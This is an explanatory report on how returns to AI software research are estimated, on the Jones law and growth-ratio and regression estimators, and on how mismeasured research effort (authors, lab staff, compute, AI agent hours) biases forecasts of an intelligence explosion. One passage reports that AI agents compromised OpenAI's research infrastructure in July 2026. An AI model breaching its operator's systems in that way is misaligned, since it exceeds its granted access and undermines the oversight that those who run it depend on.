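# Measurement error in research inputs and estimated returns to AI software research

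## How returns to AI software research are estimated

The returns to AI software research are how much AI software improves for a given increase in research effort. Software here means everything in an AI system except the hardware, including training methods, network designs, data and code. Analysts usually track its progress as software efficiency (A), which is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in a base year divided by the compute needed now. If a model that took 100 units of compute to train in the base year takes 25 today, A has risen from 1 to 4. Research effort (I), the input that drives this progress, can't be observed directly, so analysts use a proxy they can count, such as the number of authors publishing in a field or the number of staff at a laboratory.

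The returns to AI software research became a practical question once AI systems began to do some of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger research workforce, which then builds still better systems. But progress also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The feedback parameter r, also called the returns to research effort, measures which of the two effects is stronger.

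### The Jones law of motion

Nearly all estimates of r start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, the founding survey for software, write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, meaning its proportional improvement per unit of time. On the right, θ is a constant that scales the growth rate and depends on the units of measurement. The exponent λ is the input elasticity. With the level of software held fixed, one percent more effort raises the growth rate by λ percent. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work or cannot split it up.

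The exponent β is the difficulty parameter. With effort held fixed, each one percent rise in A lowers the growth rate by β percent. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, which was an easy gain that nobody can make again.

The feedback parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out a case that shows why this ratio matters, in which AI does all the research and the stock of compute stays fixed. Research effort is then proportional to software efficiency, I = cA, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same machines. Substituting cA for I in the Jones law makes the growth rate proportional to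 A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through the extra effort and divides it by 2^β through the extra difficulty.

In an example that illustrates the three cases, β = 1, so λ = r, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes twelve months.

| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Length of the first five doublings (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls to 71% | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 |
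| 1 | stays the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 2 | doubles | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 23 |

At r = 0.5, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At r = 1, it improves exponentially. At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 24 months, at the end of which A becomes infinite in the equation.

That infinity should not be taken literally, because, as Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually drop below 1 as progress runs into computational and physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth toward a vertical asymptote also requires the time taken to go once around the loop, called the generation time, to fall rapidly toward zero. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that in a model with a fixed delay in the feedback, A never becomes infinite, though it still grows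 faster than exponentially when r is above 1. An r above 1 is therefore much stronger evidence for acceleration than for a singularity.

The value of r alone does not determine how quickly progress accelerates, because the exponent λ − β equals β(r − 1) and so also depends on β. If r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before when β = 0.2, but half as long when β = 2. Forecasts of timing therefore need separate values for λ and β. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

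Li and colleagues, for example, use the same λ and β in their own model, though only as an illustration. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their deterministic equation reaches infinity after 19 months. This result is sensitive to the inputs. Lowering r from 1.39 to 1.2 while keeping β at 1.01 increases the time to about 34 months.

### The growth-ratio estimate

The simpler way to estimate r uses two averages. Suppose that effort grows at a constant rate g_I and software efficiency at a constant rate g_A. The left side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and that can only happen if the growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty: λ g_I = β g_A. Rearranged, this gives

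r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

An analyst needs only the average growth rate of each series over the same period. Tadepalli provides the most recent example for AI. Pooling four estimates gives growth in algorithmic efficiency of 0.92 log points a year, a factor of about 2.5. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown by 0.86 log points a year, a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07, so a doubling of research input is associated with slightly more than a doubling of efficiency.

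This works when progress really is steady. When it isn't, the error has a known form. Taking logarithms of the Jones law and differentiating gives

g_A / g_I = r − (growth rate of g_A) / (β g_I)

The growth ratio is too low if progress is speeding up while effort grows, and too high if progress is slowing down. The distortion is largest when β is small, because the field then takes a long time to settle into steady growth. Erdil and colleagues reach a related result by solving the equation explicitly. They find that when inputs are rising, the growth ratio is accurate if λ is large but can mislead if λ is small. For the chess engine Stockfish, which has an unusually dense record of both effort and progress, the growth ratio is about 2.4, nearly three times the 0.83 given by the fitted law of motion.

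More fundamentally, the growth ratio assumes that effort affects progress, which cannot be tested using only the average growth rates g_A and g_I. A constant rate of progress fits the Jones law with λ/β = g_A/g_I, but it fits equally well with λ = β = 0, where progress occurs at the same rate however many people work on it.

### The regression estimate

The other approach looks at how the rate of progress varies from one period to the next. Taking logarithms of the Jones law turns it into a straight-line relationship:

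log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log I + error

An analyst can fit this equation by ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. The coefficient on log I is the estimate of λ, and the coefficient on log A with its sign reversed is the estimate of β. Dividing the estimate of λ by the estimate of β gives the estimate of r.

The data requirements are much heavier. The analyst needs time series for both A and I. Estimating the three unknowns (θ, β and λ) takes at least three periods, or four with a simple error term, and useful precision takes many more. Efficiency must also rise in every period, because a period without progress has a growth rate of zero, and zero has no logarithm. The periods should also be short enough that effort does not change much within each one. Erdil and colleagues point out that these last two requirements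 conflict, since the obvious way to eliminate periods without progress is to make the periods longer.

Even a long record may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. If A and I both grow at constant rates, log A and log I are both straight lines in time, and the growth rate on the left side of the equation never changes. Suppose g_A is 1.5 times g_I. Then λ = 0.6 with β = 0.4 fits perfectly, and so does λ = 3 with β = 2. Only the ratio r = λ/β can be estimated from such data, again assuming that effort matters at all.

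Real series are never perfectly straight, but the closer they come, the less information they provide. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the sample size by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between log A and log I. For productivity and research in the United States from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 annual observations are equivalent to about 3. When they fit their model to those data, they could not reject λ = 0. This makes r imprecise too, because a ratio of two poorly determined numbers can take almost any value.

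Tadepalli's model has a second obstacle to estimating the parameters separately. Its variable A is an abstract level of technology with no natural units, and another parameter, η, is the percentage by which efficiency rises when technology rises by one percent. Because the units of A are arbitrary, data can determine only combinations such as λη/β, which plays the role of r.

### Published estimates for AI

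For most fields of AI, no available series for A is good enough for the regression. Usually there is only a single average, such as the estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves every nine months. Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian inference instead. They start with a very wide prior, under which r has a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and update it on one data point: the total progress over the period, given the number of authors publishing in the field each year.

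For computer vision this yields a median r of 1.44, with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42. The two exponents remain nearly as uncertain as before. The interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02 and the one for β from 0.22 to 4.05, so the upper bound of each is roughly twenty times the lower bound, compared with about three times for r.

For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the median is 1.58 and the interval is 0.46 to 3.67. Both medians are close to the plain growth ratios, which are 1.45 and 1.66, partly because Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which both series typically grow at a steady exponential rate. These results can reasonably be read as growth-ratio estimates with a realistic margin of uncertainty, so anything that distorts a growth ratio will distort them too.

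Ho and Whitfill applied the Jones law again in 2025, to three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and two of the three 90% intervals include 1.

| Source | Field | Proxy for effort | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
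| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, in Chan and colleagues | Three subfields of AI | Authors | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | AI, efficiency at fixed tasks | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The rows cover different kinds of efficiency. Better software translates most directly into more automated researchers when A measures inference efficiency, the compute needed to run a finished model. Tadepalli relies mainly on a measure of that kind. The computer vision figure concerns training compute, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a system needs to learn. Epoch AI warns that neither matches the simple model exactly, so r = 1 is only a rough dividing line for these two figures.

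Most of the central estimates in the table are above 1, though only one of the intervals excludes 1. Tadepalli surveys the wider literature on software and finds published central values from 0.8 to 4. An accelerating loop therefore looks somewhat more likely than a fading one. Tadepalli's simulations give a similar result, with the efficiency ratio exceeding 1 in 56% of draws.

The intervals are also too narrow. Erdil and colleagues allow for randomness in progress but treat author counts as an exact measure of research effort. They acknowledge that their results are useful only if the input is well chosen. Ho and Whitfill's intervals have the same limitation. Tadepalli lets the growth of research labour vary between 0.64 and 1.15 log points a year, which alone moves r from 1.44 down to 0.80 when efficiency growth is held at 0.92. But the simulation still equates research labour with research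 effort, and even a small error in that assumption matters. If true effort grew by 0.93 log points a year instead of 0.86, the central estimate would be below 1.

Chan and colleagues caution that imperfect proxies for research labour could bias r in either direction. When author or staff numbers mismeasure research effort, the direction and size of the bias depend on the kind of error and on which of the two estimators the analyst used.

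## Measures of AI research effort and the errors in them

Research effort is all the work that goes into making software more efficient, weighted by its quality. Proxies include authors and papers, laboratory staff, research spending, compute for experiments, and tests of proposed improvements. Each leaves out some research and includes some activity unrelated to software efficiency.

Analysts have to choose a proxy for research effort mostly on judgement, so it is important to know the errors in each one. In principle they could choose the proxy that best explains the rate of progress, but Erdil and colleagues think this is far too optimistic in practice. They propose that, at a minimum, the data should reject λ = 0 for any serious proxy, and they report that often no available proxy passes this test.

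### Authors and papers

The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning in the previous section rely on OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work that labels papers with subjects, called concepts. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues count the distinct people who wrote papers labeled both "computer vision" and "deep learning" (the use of neural networks with many layers). For reinforcement learning, they use a single label. Ho and Whitfill use the same database but count papers, so a researcher who publishes five papers counts for more than one who publishes one. For language models, they combine the labels for natural language processing and deep learning.

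An author count gives the same weight to a full-time specialist and to a student who helped with one paper. A paper count avoids this problem, but it changes with the amount of work that goes into each paper. If writing tools let each researcher publish twice as often, the paper count doubles with no change in research effort.

The choice of labels matters more than either of these faults. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, narrow measures of effort often grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a smaller base. Their example is computer chess, where an analyst could reasonably count the people working on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. The same problem affects their figures for vision, where efficiency doubled every nine months. A growth ratio of 1.45 therefore implies that the author count grew by about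 0.64 log points a year. Some of those authors were probably vision researchers who switched to neural networks during the 2010s. They enter the count as newcomers even though vision research as a whole gained nobody. If a broader count grew half as fast, the growth ratio would be 2.9. But a broader count would also include many papers unrelated to neural network efficiency.

AI research also uses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, uses residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers. These came from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the research that produced them. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had the same problem when they studied research productivity in American industries. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but electric generators, compact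 fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it. They dropped the case because they couldn't construct a research series that covered all of this work.

Author counts miss a growing amount of unpublished research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning, the rules that relate compute to performance, remain largely unpublished. An engineer who spends the year on such methods at a company may not appear in OpenAlex. As research moves from universities to companies that keep their methods secret, author counts will tend to grow more slowly than research effort.

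It is also unclear whether papers measure research effort. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses papers and patents to measure the output of AI research, so the same sort of series is an input in one study and an output in another. A change in the law can also raise the number of patent filings without any change in research.

### Laboratory staff

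Counts of employees at AI laboratories also cover unpublished work. Tadepalli averages two growth rates for the period since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, 0.85 log points a year for OpenAI's staff and about 0.88 for staff across the laboratories that Epoch AI follows. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, or 0.69 to 1.10 log points a year. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found a similar range for OpenAI and Anthropic.

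These counts include everyone on the payroll. After 2022 the laboratories also became large businesses, which need salespeople, lawyers and support staff. If researchers fell from 60% to 40% of employees over three years, the number of researchers grew by 0.14 log points a year less than headcount. Tadepalli's staff growth of 0.86 would then correspond to 0.72 for researchers, and the central estimate of r would rise from 1.07 to about 1.27. The 60% and 40% shares are only illustrative, since the laboratories don't publish the split. Even a count of research staff would be imprecise. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its report on how its researchers use AI, "researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

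Laboratory counts also omit researchers outside the leading laboratories. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% (0.21 log points) a year, according to Tadepalli. If half of the relevant effort takes place in the leading laboratories and half in a wider field that grows at the sector's rate, total effort grows by 0.53 log points a year instead of 0.86, and r is 1.7. Ho and Whitfill expect an error in this direction because academic research has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories have. But they note that outside ideas may be much less useful if nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models, which is a reason to discount the error.

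A headcount gives the newest recruit the same weight as the average researcher. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu's argument that people who join a growing field may be less productive than those already there, a problem that can remain even after spending figures are adjusted for wages. For example, if effort grows only 90% as fast as headcount, the growth ratio calculated from headcount is 90% of the true r, so an estimate of 1.07 should be 1.19.

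A laboratory that doubles its human staff may have to lower its hiring standards, but one that runs twice as many copies of an AI system gets copies of the same quality. An r estimated from headcounts includes the effect of declining human quality, so it may understate the returns to adding identical automated researchers.

### Spending and experimental compute

Research spending combines people and machines in one unit, dollars, but dollars are hard to convert into effort. Cunningham and colleagues express the growth of effort as the growth of total research spending minus the growth of input prices, so the analyst needs a price index. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues divided spending by an estimate of researchers' wages, based on the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

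Wages are a poor price index for adjusting AI laboratories' spending, because the laboratories spend heavily on compute, whose price falls rapidly while wages don't. Cunningham and colleagues report that no existing index fits this mixture. They also found no public record of the laboratories' total research spending over time. If a laboratory spends enough to bid up the price of chips or of experienced researchers, doubling its budget less than doubles its research effort.

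An analyst can avoid the price index by measuring quantities and weighting them:

g_I = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Here L is human research labour, E is experimental compute, K is the compute that runs AI systems as research assistants, and each S is the corresponding input's share of research spending. Using these shares as weights assumes that laboratories get the most research for their money, buying each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much research as the last dollar spent on any other. Under constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by one percent. If laboratories misjudge what compute or researchers contribute, the weights will be wrong too.

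Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute on the final training runs of its models and the other 90% on experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. Outsiders can't see how quickly this experimental compute grows, so they substitute the growth in the stock of all AI chips, which is about 3.3-fold a year, and round it to threefold. The substitution is accurate only if experiments take a constant share of the chips. If serving customers takes a growing share, experimental compute grows more slowly than the stock of chips.

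The purpose of compute can also change while its quantity stays the same. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and restricted the systems it used for training. Until 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on its newest class of models, Astra, went to testing safety and security improvements. Further restrictions began on 7 August. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. A count of total chip-hours would have shown nearly constant effort throughout that week.

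Douglas and Verstyuk use American national statistics to cover a longer period. They measure labour by the number of people in computing occupations, and compute by the country's whole stock of computing capital, assuming that AI research uses a constant fraction of it. They find reasons to doubt this assumption. The revenue of Nvidia, the main producer of the chips that AI uses, was equal to 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing capital rose in proportion to these percentages, the compute available to AI grew by about 0.15 log points a year more between 2010 and 2022 than their series shows.

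### Tests per day

The developers of the chess engine Stockfish test proposed changes on Fishtest, a distributed platform, and Erdil and colleagues use the number of tests completed each day as their proxy for research effort. The 30-day average of this count grew by 23% a year, while Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55%. The proxy also passes their minimum test, since they can reject λ = 0 (p = 0.004).

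A daily count still treats a small adjustment and a major redesign as equal, and it leaves out the thinking that comes before a test and any work done elsewhere. The largest jump in Stockfish's efficiency came in 2020, when its developers adopted a lightweight neural network for evaluating positions. Programmers had first developed this method for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and none of their work appears in the Fishtest record.

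### Research by AI agents

Staff counts became a worse proxy for research effort in 2026, because AI agents began to do substantial work inside the laboratories. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a family of models, reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models that write code for the company itself) grew 100-fold over the preceding six months. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes), grew about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI adds that such figures don't by themselves measure research progress.

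The company's September report compares the hours agents run with the hours people work. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its employees worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total effort per human workday would have risen from less than 2 workdays to 4.1 in about two and a half months, with no change in headcount.

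An agent's day is probably worth much less than that. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. The figures also cover most but not all of the agents' use. True effort at OpenAI therefore very likely grew faster than staff and more slowly than agent-hours, but those two rates are very far apart. A more precise estimate would require data that only the laboratories have, such as their spending on running agents for research.

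### Kinds of measurement error

Let x be the logarithm of true research effort and w the logarithm of the proxy, so that the error is w − x. This error can take several forms, and how much it distorts estimated returns depends on how it varies over time.

An error that multiplies research effort by a constant factor does not affect the estimates of λ and β. If researchers always make up 60% of a laboratory's employees, headcount is always 1.67 times the number of researchers, so w exceeds x by 0.51 every year and both series have the same growth rates. In a regression, the 0.51 changes only the estimate of the constant term, log θ. OpenAI's broad definition of "researcher" therefore does not affect the estimates of λ and β as long as the mix of jobs stays the same.

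Classical error is random and unrelated to true effort, the level of software, or other causes of progress. Test counts from Fishtest probably contain this kind of error. Developers may submit many small changes one month and a few ambitious ones the next, so the number of tests changes while effort stays the same. Such errors make the proxy more variable than effort itself and shrink regression estimates of λ toward zero, an effect called attenuation.

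Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, reverses the relationship, so that true effort scatters around a value the analyst assigns. The constant fraction that Douglas and Verstyuk apply to computing capital would produce this error if AI's real share varied from year to year around that fraction without any trend. True effort would then vary more than the proxy. The scatter makes a regression less precise, but it doesn't bias the estimate of λ as long as it is unrelated to both the assigned value and the level of software.

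The Nvidia figures show, however, that AI's share of computing did have a trend. A trend in the error is called drift error, and it makes a proxy grow faster or slower than true effort. Headcount grows too fast if sales teams grow faster than research teams, and too slowly if agents take on more of the research. The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody has the data to tell whether they do.

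The last kind of error depends on progress itself. A breakthrough can attract thousands of newcomers who write papers about it without making anything more efficient, so the paper count rises because software improved. Erdil and colleagues raise a related problem for Stockfish, where real effort may respond to how promising the research looks. Both problems make it hard to tell cause from effect, though the second isn't a measurement error because the added effort is real. A regression will tend to overstate λ if the extra papers appear in the same year as the breakthrough, and understate it if they appear in the quieter years that follow.

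### Drift error in the growth ratio

For the growth-ratio estimate, drift error is the most damaging, and its effect has a simple form. Write g_P for the growth rate of the proxy and g_I for that of true effort. When growth is steady, r = g_A/g_I, but the analyst calculates g_A/g_P. Therefore

estimate of r = r × (g_I / g_P)

A proxy that grows 20% faster than effort gives an estimate that is 17% too low, while one that grows 20% slower gives an estimate that is 25% too high. More years of data don't reduce this error, because the difference in growth rates continues through all of them.

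Classical error affects the estimated growth rate less over longer periods. The growth rate between two dates depends only on the first and last values of the proxy, so if each has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the growth rate over T years has an error with standard deviation s√2/T. If s is 0.2, or roughly 20%, this is 0.09 log points a year over three years and 0.03 over ten. The record for the leading laboratories since ChatGPT covers about three years. An error of 0.09 in either direction would move Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 to 0.96 or 1.20, so random errors aren't yet negligible for these laboratories.

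The estimates based on laboratory data show how much depends on the growth rate of effort. Ho and Whitfill take efficiency growth of 1.1 log points a year, staff growth of 0.85 and compute growth of 1.3, and they give compute a weight of 0.67. This yields

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

If the denominator counted only staff, r would be 1.29. The weight of 0.67 for compute is the midpoint of a guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending, and r is 0.99 at 59% and 0.93 at 75%. Douglas and Verstyuk calculate that capital of all kinds accounts for about 20% of the value that American research and development organisations produce. If compute had that weight in an AI laboratory, Ho and Whitfill's growth rates would give an r of 1.17.

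Ho and Whitfill's compute figure also doesn't account for falling prices. The 1.3 log points a year is the growth of OpenAI's dollar spending on compute, and each dollar buys more compute every year. Tadepalli cites an estimate that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year for the same money. If this applies to OpenAI's purchases, the quantity of compute grew by about 1.56 log points a year, total effort grew by 1.33, and r falls from 0.96 to 0.83. Ho and Whitfill didn't make this adjustment, and it is here only to illustrate how much falling prices could change the estimate.

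Cunningham and colleagues get a round number, r = 1, in a different way. They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple every year, so every growth rate is ln 3, or 1.10. An advantage of this assumption is that the unknown spending shares don't affect r, because the average of equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. But threefold is the top of their range for staff growth. If staff only doubled each year and had a weight of one third, r would be 1.14.

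Their calculation also leaves out the compute that runs AI agents, for which they had no spending data. They recognise that OpenAI's July figures imply much faster current growth in effort, but they keep the threefold rate, partly because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024. A 100-fold rise in agents' share of research compute over six months is 4.6 log points, or 9.2 at an annual rate, on top of the growth in total research compute. In a rough calculation, if agents had a weight of just 2% and efficiency still tripled each year, r would fall from 1 to about 0.86. Growth this fast can't last, since a share cannot exceed 100%, but including it would greatly change a growth ratio calculated over 2026.

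Tadepalli's calibration gives the fullest list of alternatives. The table applies the growth ratio to each, with efficiency growth fixed at Tadepalli's baseline of 0.92 log points a year. The first and third ratios are illustrations, not published estimates of r.

| Measure of research effort | Growth (log points a year) | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
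| Lower end of Tadepalli's range | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Software researchers, inferred from another model's calibration | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| Staff at leading laboratories (baseline) | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Laboratory staff and experimental compute combined | 1.15 | 0.80 |

The range from 0.64 to 1.15 is less well founded than it looks, because only its upper end, Ho and Whitfill's combination of staff and compute, is a measurement. Tadepalli chose the lower end to be proportionally as far below the baseline as the upper end is above it. The 23% growth of the sector's staff is far outside the range.

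The staff and efficiency figures also cover different periods, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The staff figures begin in late 2022. The efficiency figure gives half its weight to prices of running AI models between April 2024 and November 2025, and most of the other half to studies that begin in 2012. The ratio therefore combines progress from one period with effort from another, which matters if efficiency grew at a different rate in 2023 than in the other years.

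### Input error compared with uncertainty about efficiency

Errors in measuring effort may still matter less than errors in measuring progress. Tadepalli tests this with a simulation that draws every input at random from its range and checks whether an intelligence explosion follows, meaning that AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in computing hardware or human researchers. An explosion requires that r is above 1 and that AI takes over research tasks quickly enough. It occurs in 49% of the draws.

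Tadepalli then estimates how much of the uncertainty about that outcome would disappear if some of the inputs were known exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, and knowing the growth of research effort would remove 11%. Knowing all the inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24%. The rest comes from efficiency progress and the other inputs in combination. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

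Published estimates of efficiency progress disagree widely. Those in Tadepalli's four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year, which would put r between 0.10 and 1.36 if effort growth is held at 0.86. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. Dividing the logs of these by their figure for effort growth gives values of r from 0.37 to 2.1.

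On current evidence, input error isn't the largest problem, but this ranking depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. In the simulation, the logarithm of growth has a standard deviation of 0.40 for efficiency and only 0.17 for effort. If the range for effort growth extended down to the whole sector's 0.21, the standard deviation for effort would be about 0.49, larger than that for efficiency. Few analysts would give the sector-wide count that much weight, because much of the sector's staff doesn't work on the efficiency of leading models. But the 11% reflects only uncertainty about how fast laboratory labour grows, not about whether laboratory labour is the right thing to count.

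## How random error lowers the estimated input elasticity

A proxy can give the wrong λ in a regression even if its average growth rate is exactly right. The regression estimates λ from year-to-year changes, and in a noisy proxy many of those changes are errors. This usually biases the estimate toward zero (attenuation), and collecting more years of the same data doesn't remove the bias.

### Attenuation with one explanatory variable

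The algebra is easiest if the level of software has no effect on the rate of progress (β = 0). Let y be the logarithm of the growth rate of A, x the logarithm of true research effort, and e everything else that affects progress. The Jones law is then a straight line,

y = c + λx + e

where c is a constant. The analyst doesn't have x, only the proxy w = x + u, where u is the measurement error. With one explanatory variable, the least-squares slope is the covariance of w and y (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of w. Substituting for w and y splits the covariance into four terms:

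cov(w, y) = λ var(x) + λ cov(x, u) + cov(x, e) + cov(u, e)

Classical error is unrelated to x and e, so both terms that contain u are zero. The term cov(x, e) is also zero if effort is unrelated to the other causes of progress. That leaves λ var(x). The variance of the proxy is var(x) + var(u), so in a large sample the slope tends to

λ × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)) = λR

where R is the reliability of the proxy. If a fifth of the proxy's variance is error, R is 0.8, and a true λ of 1 shows up as 0.8.

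A four-period example shows why random error lowers the estimate. The true λ is 1, so progress equals effort, and the proxy for effort is either 1 too high or 1 too low.

| Period | True effort (x) | Progress (y) | Proxy (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The slope of y on w is 0.5, half the true value. The proxy runs from 0 to 4 while progress runs only from 1 to 3, so each unit of the proxy goes with half a unit of progress. Period 4 has the highest proxy partly because its error was positive, so progress in that period is lower than the proxy would suggest. Period 1 has the lowest proxy partly because its error was negative, so progress is higher than the proxy would suggest. High values of a noisy proxy are too high on average and low values are too low, which flattens the fitted line.

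If the same errors are in the outcome instead, the analyst knows effort exactly but records progress as 0, 2, 2 and 4. Average recorded progress is still 1 at an effort of 1 and 3 at an effort of 3, so the estimated slope is 1, which is correct. Errors in the outcome cancel out at each level of effort, so they only scatter the points around the right line and increase the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's random uncertainty.

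The bias can be large even for things that are fairly easy to count. The econometrician Jerry Hausman cites David Card's review of studies that estimate how much an extra year of schooling raises wages. Card found that the downward bias was often between 25% and 33%, which means the true coefficient was multiplied by 0.67 to 0.75. Research effort is surely harder to measure than years of schooling.

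### The assumptions behind the formula

Without the assumptions about u and e, the slope tends to

[λ var(x) + λ cov(x, u) + cov(x, e) + cov(u, e)] / var(w)

and each covariance can move the estimate.

The assumption that the error is unrelated to true effort often fails. Bound, Brown and colleagues, in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, compared workers' reported earnings with employer and Social Security records. The errors were negatively related to true earnings, so high earners tended to underreport relative to low earners. This reduces the attenuation when earnings are the explanatory variable, because the errors partly offset the true differences in earnings.

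A similar pattern could arise in AI if laboratories publish a smaller share of their work as they grow. If a 10% rise in effort produces only an 8% rise in papers, with no other error, the estimated slope is λ/0.8, which is 25% too high. Adding random noise would lower the slope, possibly to below λ. Berkson error is the special case in which the negative relation between error and effort exactly cancels the attenuation.

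Derivative papers that appear in the same year as a breakthrough make cov(u, e) positive, which raises the estimate. This cancels the attenuation when cov(u, e) equals λ var(u), and if the covariance is any larger, the regression overstates λ. Paper counts are more prone to this problem than staff counts, because a laboratory can't hire and train people as fast as authors can write follow-up papers.

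The remaining covariance, cov(x, e), is positive if researchers move into promising fields. The estimate is then too high even with a perfect measure of effort, so noise could bring it closer to the true elasticity by shrinking it.

The formula also assumes that λ is the same at every level of effort. If doubling effort helps more in a small field than in a large one, λ varies with effort, and random error makes that variation harder to see as well as lowering the estimated slope.

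### Partial reliability

The regression for AI has a second explanatory variable, the level of software. Writing a for log A, the equation is

y = c − βa + λx + e

and this makes noise in the proxy far more damaging. With two explanatory variables, least squares estimates λ only from the part of the proxy that log A can't explain. An analyst can get the same estimate in two steps, by regressing the proxy on log A and then regressing progress on the leftover part. Any growth that effort and software have in common drops out at the first step.

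It's easiest to see the effect by setting the variance of the proxy to 1. True effort then contributes R of the variance and error contributes 1 − R. If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and log A, then log A explains a share ρ² of the proxy and leaves 1 − ρ². The error has nothing to do with log A, so all of it remains in the leftover part. True effort makes up the rest, (1 − ρ²) − (1 − R), which is R − ρ². The partial reliability is therefore

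κ = (R − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

and the estimate of λ tends to κλ. This is a case of a general rule in Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* (1986): if the other explanatory variables contain no error, an analyst can sweep them out of the data and apply the one-variable formula to what is left. The estimate of β changes too, so r doesn't simply shrink by the factor κ.

When ρ is zero, κ equals R. As ρ rises, log A removes more of the true variation in effort and none of the noise.

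| Reliability (R) | κ if ρ = 0 | κ if ρ = 0.5 | κ if ρ = 0.9 | κ if ρ = 0.974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

The last column uses the correlation that Erdil and colleagues report between American productivity and the number of researchers. At that correlation, a proxy with a reliability of 0.99 lowers the estimate of λ by about a fifth, and one with a reliability of 0.95 lowers it nearly to zero, though either reliability would count as excellent in most fields.

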